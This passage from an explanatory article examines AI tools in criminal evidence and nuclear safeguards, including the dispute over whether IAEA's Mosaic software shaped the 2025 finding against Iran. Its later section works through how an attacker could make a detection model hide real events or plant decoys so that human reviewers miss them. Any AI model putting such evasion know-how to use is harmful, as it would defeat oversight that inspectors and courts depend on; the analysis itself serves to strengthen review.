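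Prosecutors can avoid some of this conflict by using AI only to find evidence and asking human experts to interpret the original images in court. The Strathclyde team took this approach with Police Scotland, building a tool that uses thermal satellite images to suggest where to investigate. Its output is not meant to be courtroom evidence. Proof of guilt then depends less on the model, but the defence may still need to know what it caused investigators to overlook.

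### The dispute over AI and the IAEA's findings on Iran

The IAEA's use of software became a political issue after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 12 June, the day before the Israeli strikes began, the agency's Board of Governors had passed a resolution finding Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. An article on the website of the Ron Paul Institute, an American group opposed to military intervention, said the resolution was reportedly based on information from IAEA software.

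The claim goes back to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which described a tool from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, at the core of the IAEA's $50 million Mosaic platform. The tool mapped connections between people, places and nuclear materials, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. It could draw on about 400 million digital objects from around the world, including satellite photographs and social media posts.

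Byline Times' *Palantir's Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) alleged that the Mosaic platform had flagged an apparent surge in enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025. Israel reportedly based its intelligence on the platform's assessment that Iran might be weeks from producing several weapons. The article also argued that Palantir had a conflict of interest because it supplied both the nuclear inspectorate and the armed forces.

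Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected the accusation about AI before that article appeared. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of his October press conference at the UN, quotes him denying that inspectors blindly follow "some mysterious AI platform". *We must return to diplomacy* (Le Masurier, Falk and Schaeffner, 2025) quotes him telling France 24 in November that "our conclusions are made by human inspectors, not machines". Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) reports the same remark with "findings" instead of "conclusions".

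Grossi also denied that his agency's report had caused the war, arguing that it contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier reports (UNifeed, *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER*, 2025). The IAEA had completed the report by the end of May, so an alert between 6 and 12 June couldn't have influenced it. Le Masurier and colleagues report that the Board based its resolution on Iran's failure to explain undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Inspectors had also checked Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium in person a few days before the attacks, so the agency didn't have to infer the stock's size from Mosaic.

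The agency's procedure also suggests that software did not make the finding. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, explains that technical staff assess whether a state is meeting its obligations, the director general reports to the Board, and the Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance. That decision can be political. A finding of non-compliance also doesn't prove that a state has a secret weapons programme, because a state can break its obligations in other ways.

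The available evidence therefore doesn't support the charge that an AI platform produced the finding against Iran. But Grossi's answer leaves open how much software influenced where inspectors looked. According to Citizen Portal's summary of his October statement, Grossi denied only that the agency used Mosaic as a substitute for inspections. Le Masurier and colleagues describe a broader denial that it used such systems to judge compliance. Neither denial rules out the planning role that Bloomberg described in 2018.

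That role could be open to manipulation. Bloomberg quotes Andreas Persbo, then head of the verification group Vertic, warning that false assumptions could make analysts believe "shadows are real". The article also discusses documents that Israel said it had taken from Tehran, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group thought that even a small amount of false information could cause many unnecessary inspections and endanger the nuclear agreement. A rival state could exploit this even if the software never reached a finding, because a series of fruitless inspections might be enough to damage cooperation.

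The IAEA's 2025 workshop report recommended audits, documentation and internal tests of models on satellite images. If the agency recorded which inspections software had prompted and what inspectors found, it could test the software's influence directly. Publishing these records in full could show states how to avoid inspection, so an outside auditor might have to review them in confidence.

### When a model chooses what people see

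Human review works well against false alarms from attacks that would not fool a person. Suppose a positive output has a likelihood ratio of 15 because there is a 5% chance that an attacker forced it. A reviewer then checks the output and, independently of the model, judges 95% of both real and false events correctly. If the reviewer confirms the output, the ratio rises to about 290. Review would help less against a convincing decoy, which could fool the reviewer too.

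The reviewer can't provide the same help when the model hides an event. The chance of finding it is

chance the model selects it × chance the reviewer recognises it

If a model detects 90% of real events and a reviewer correctly identifies 95% of those, the chance that a real event passes both steps is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. If an attacker hides half of all real events from the model, the model flags only 45%, and the combined chance falls to about 43%. A reviewer who never made a mistake would raise it only to 45%. In the Joint Research Centre's Euratom example, even the most careful inspector could miss an event among the 689 that the tool left unflagged.

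Grossi's assurance about human inspectors is more convincing when inspectors can use a radiation reading, a broken seal or a gap in a plant's accounts to find footage that the model did not flag. It would be less convincing if the same model also filtered the readings and accounts they saw.

Reviewers may also trust a model too readily if they see its answer first. A monitor could give them a mix of flagged and unflagged items and hide the model's scores until they had recorded their own judgments. This would test both the reviewers and the model, but like other spot checks, it could miss a single suppressed event.

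In criminal cases, AI search can also cause investigators to miss evidence that helps the accused, which the ICC's prosecutor has a duty to investigate along with evidence of guilt. A model trained to find cluster bombs might rank a video of their remains near the top of an archive and a video of weapons stored in the same building near the bottom. An expert could correctly confirm every bomb the model found without seeing the second video, which might matter to whether the attack was lawful. The defence would have a better chance of finding it with access to the whole archive and search tools it could adapt to its own questions.
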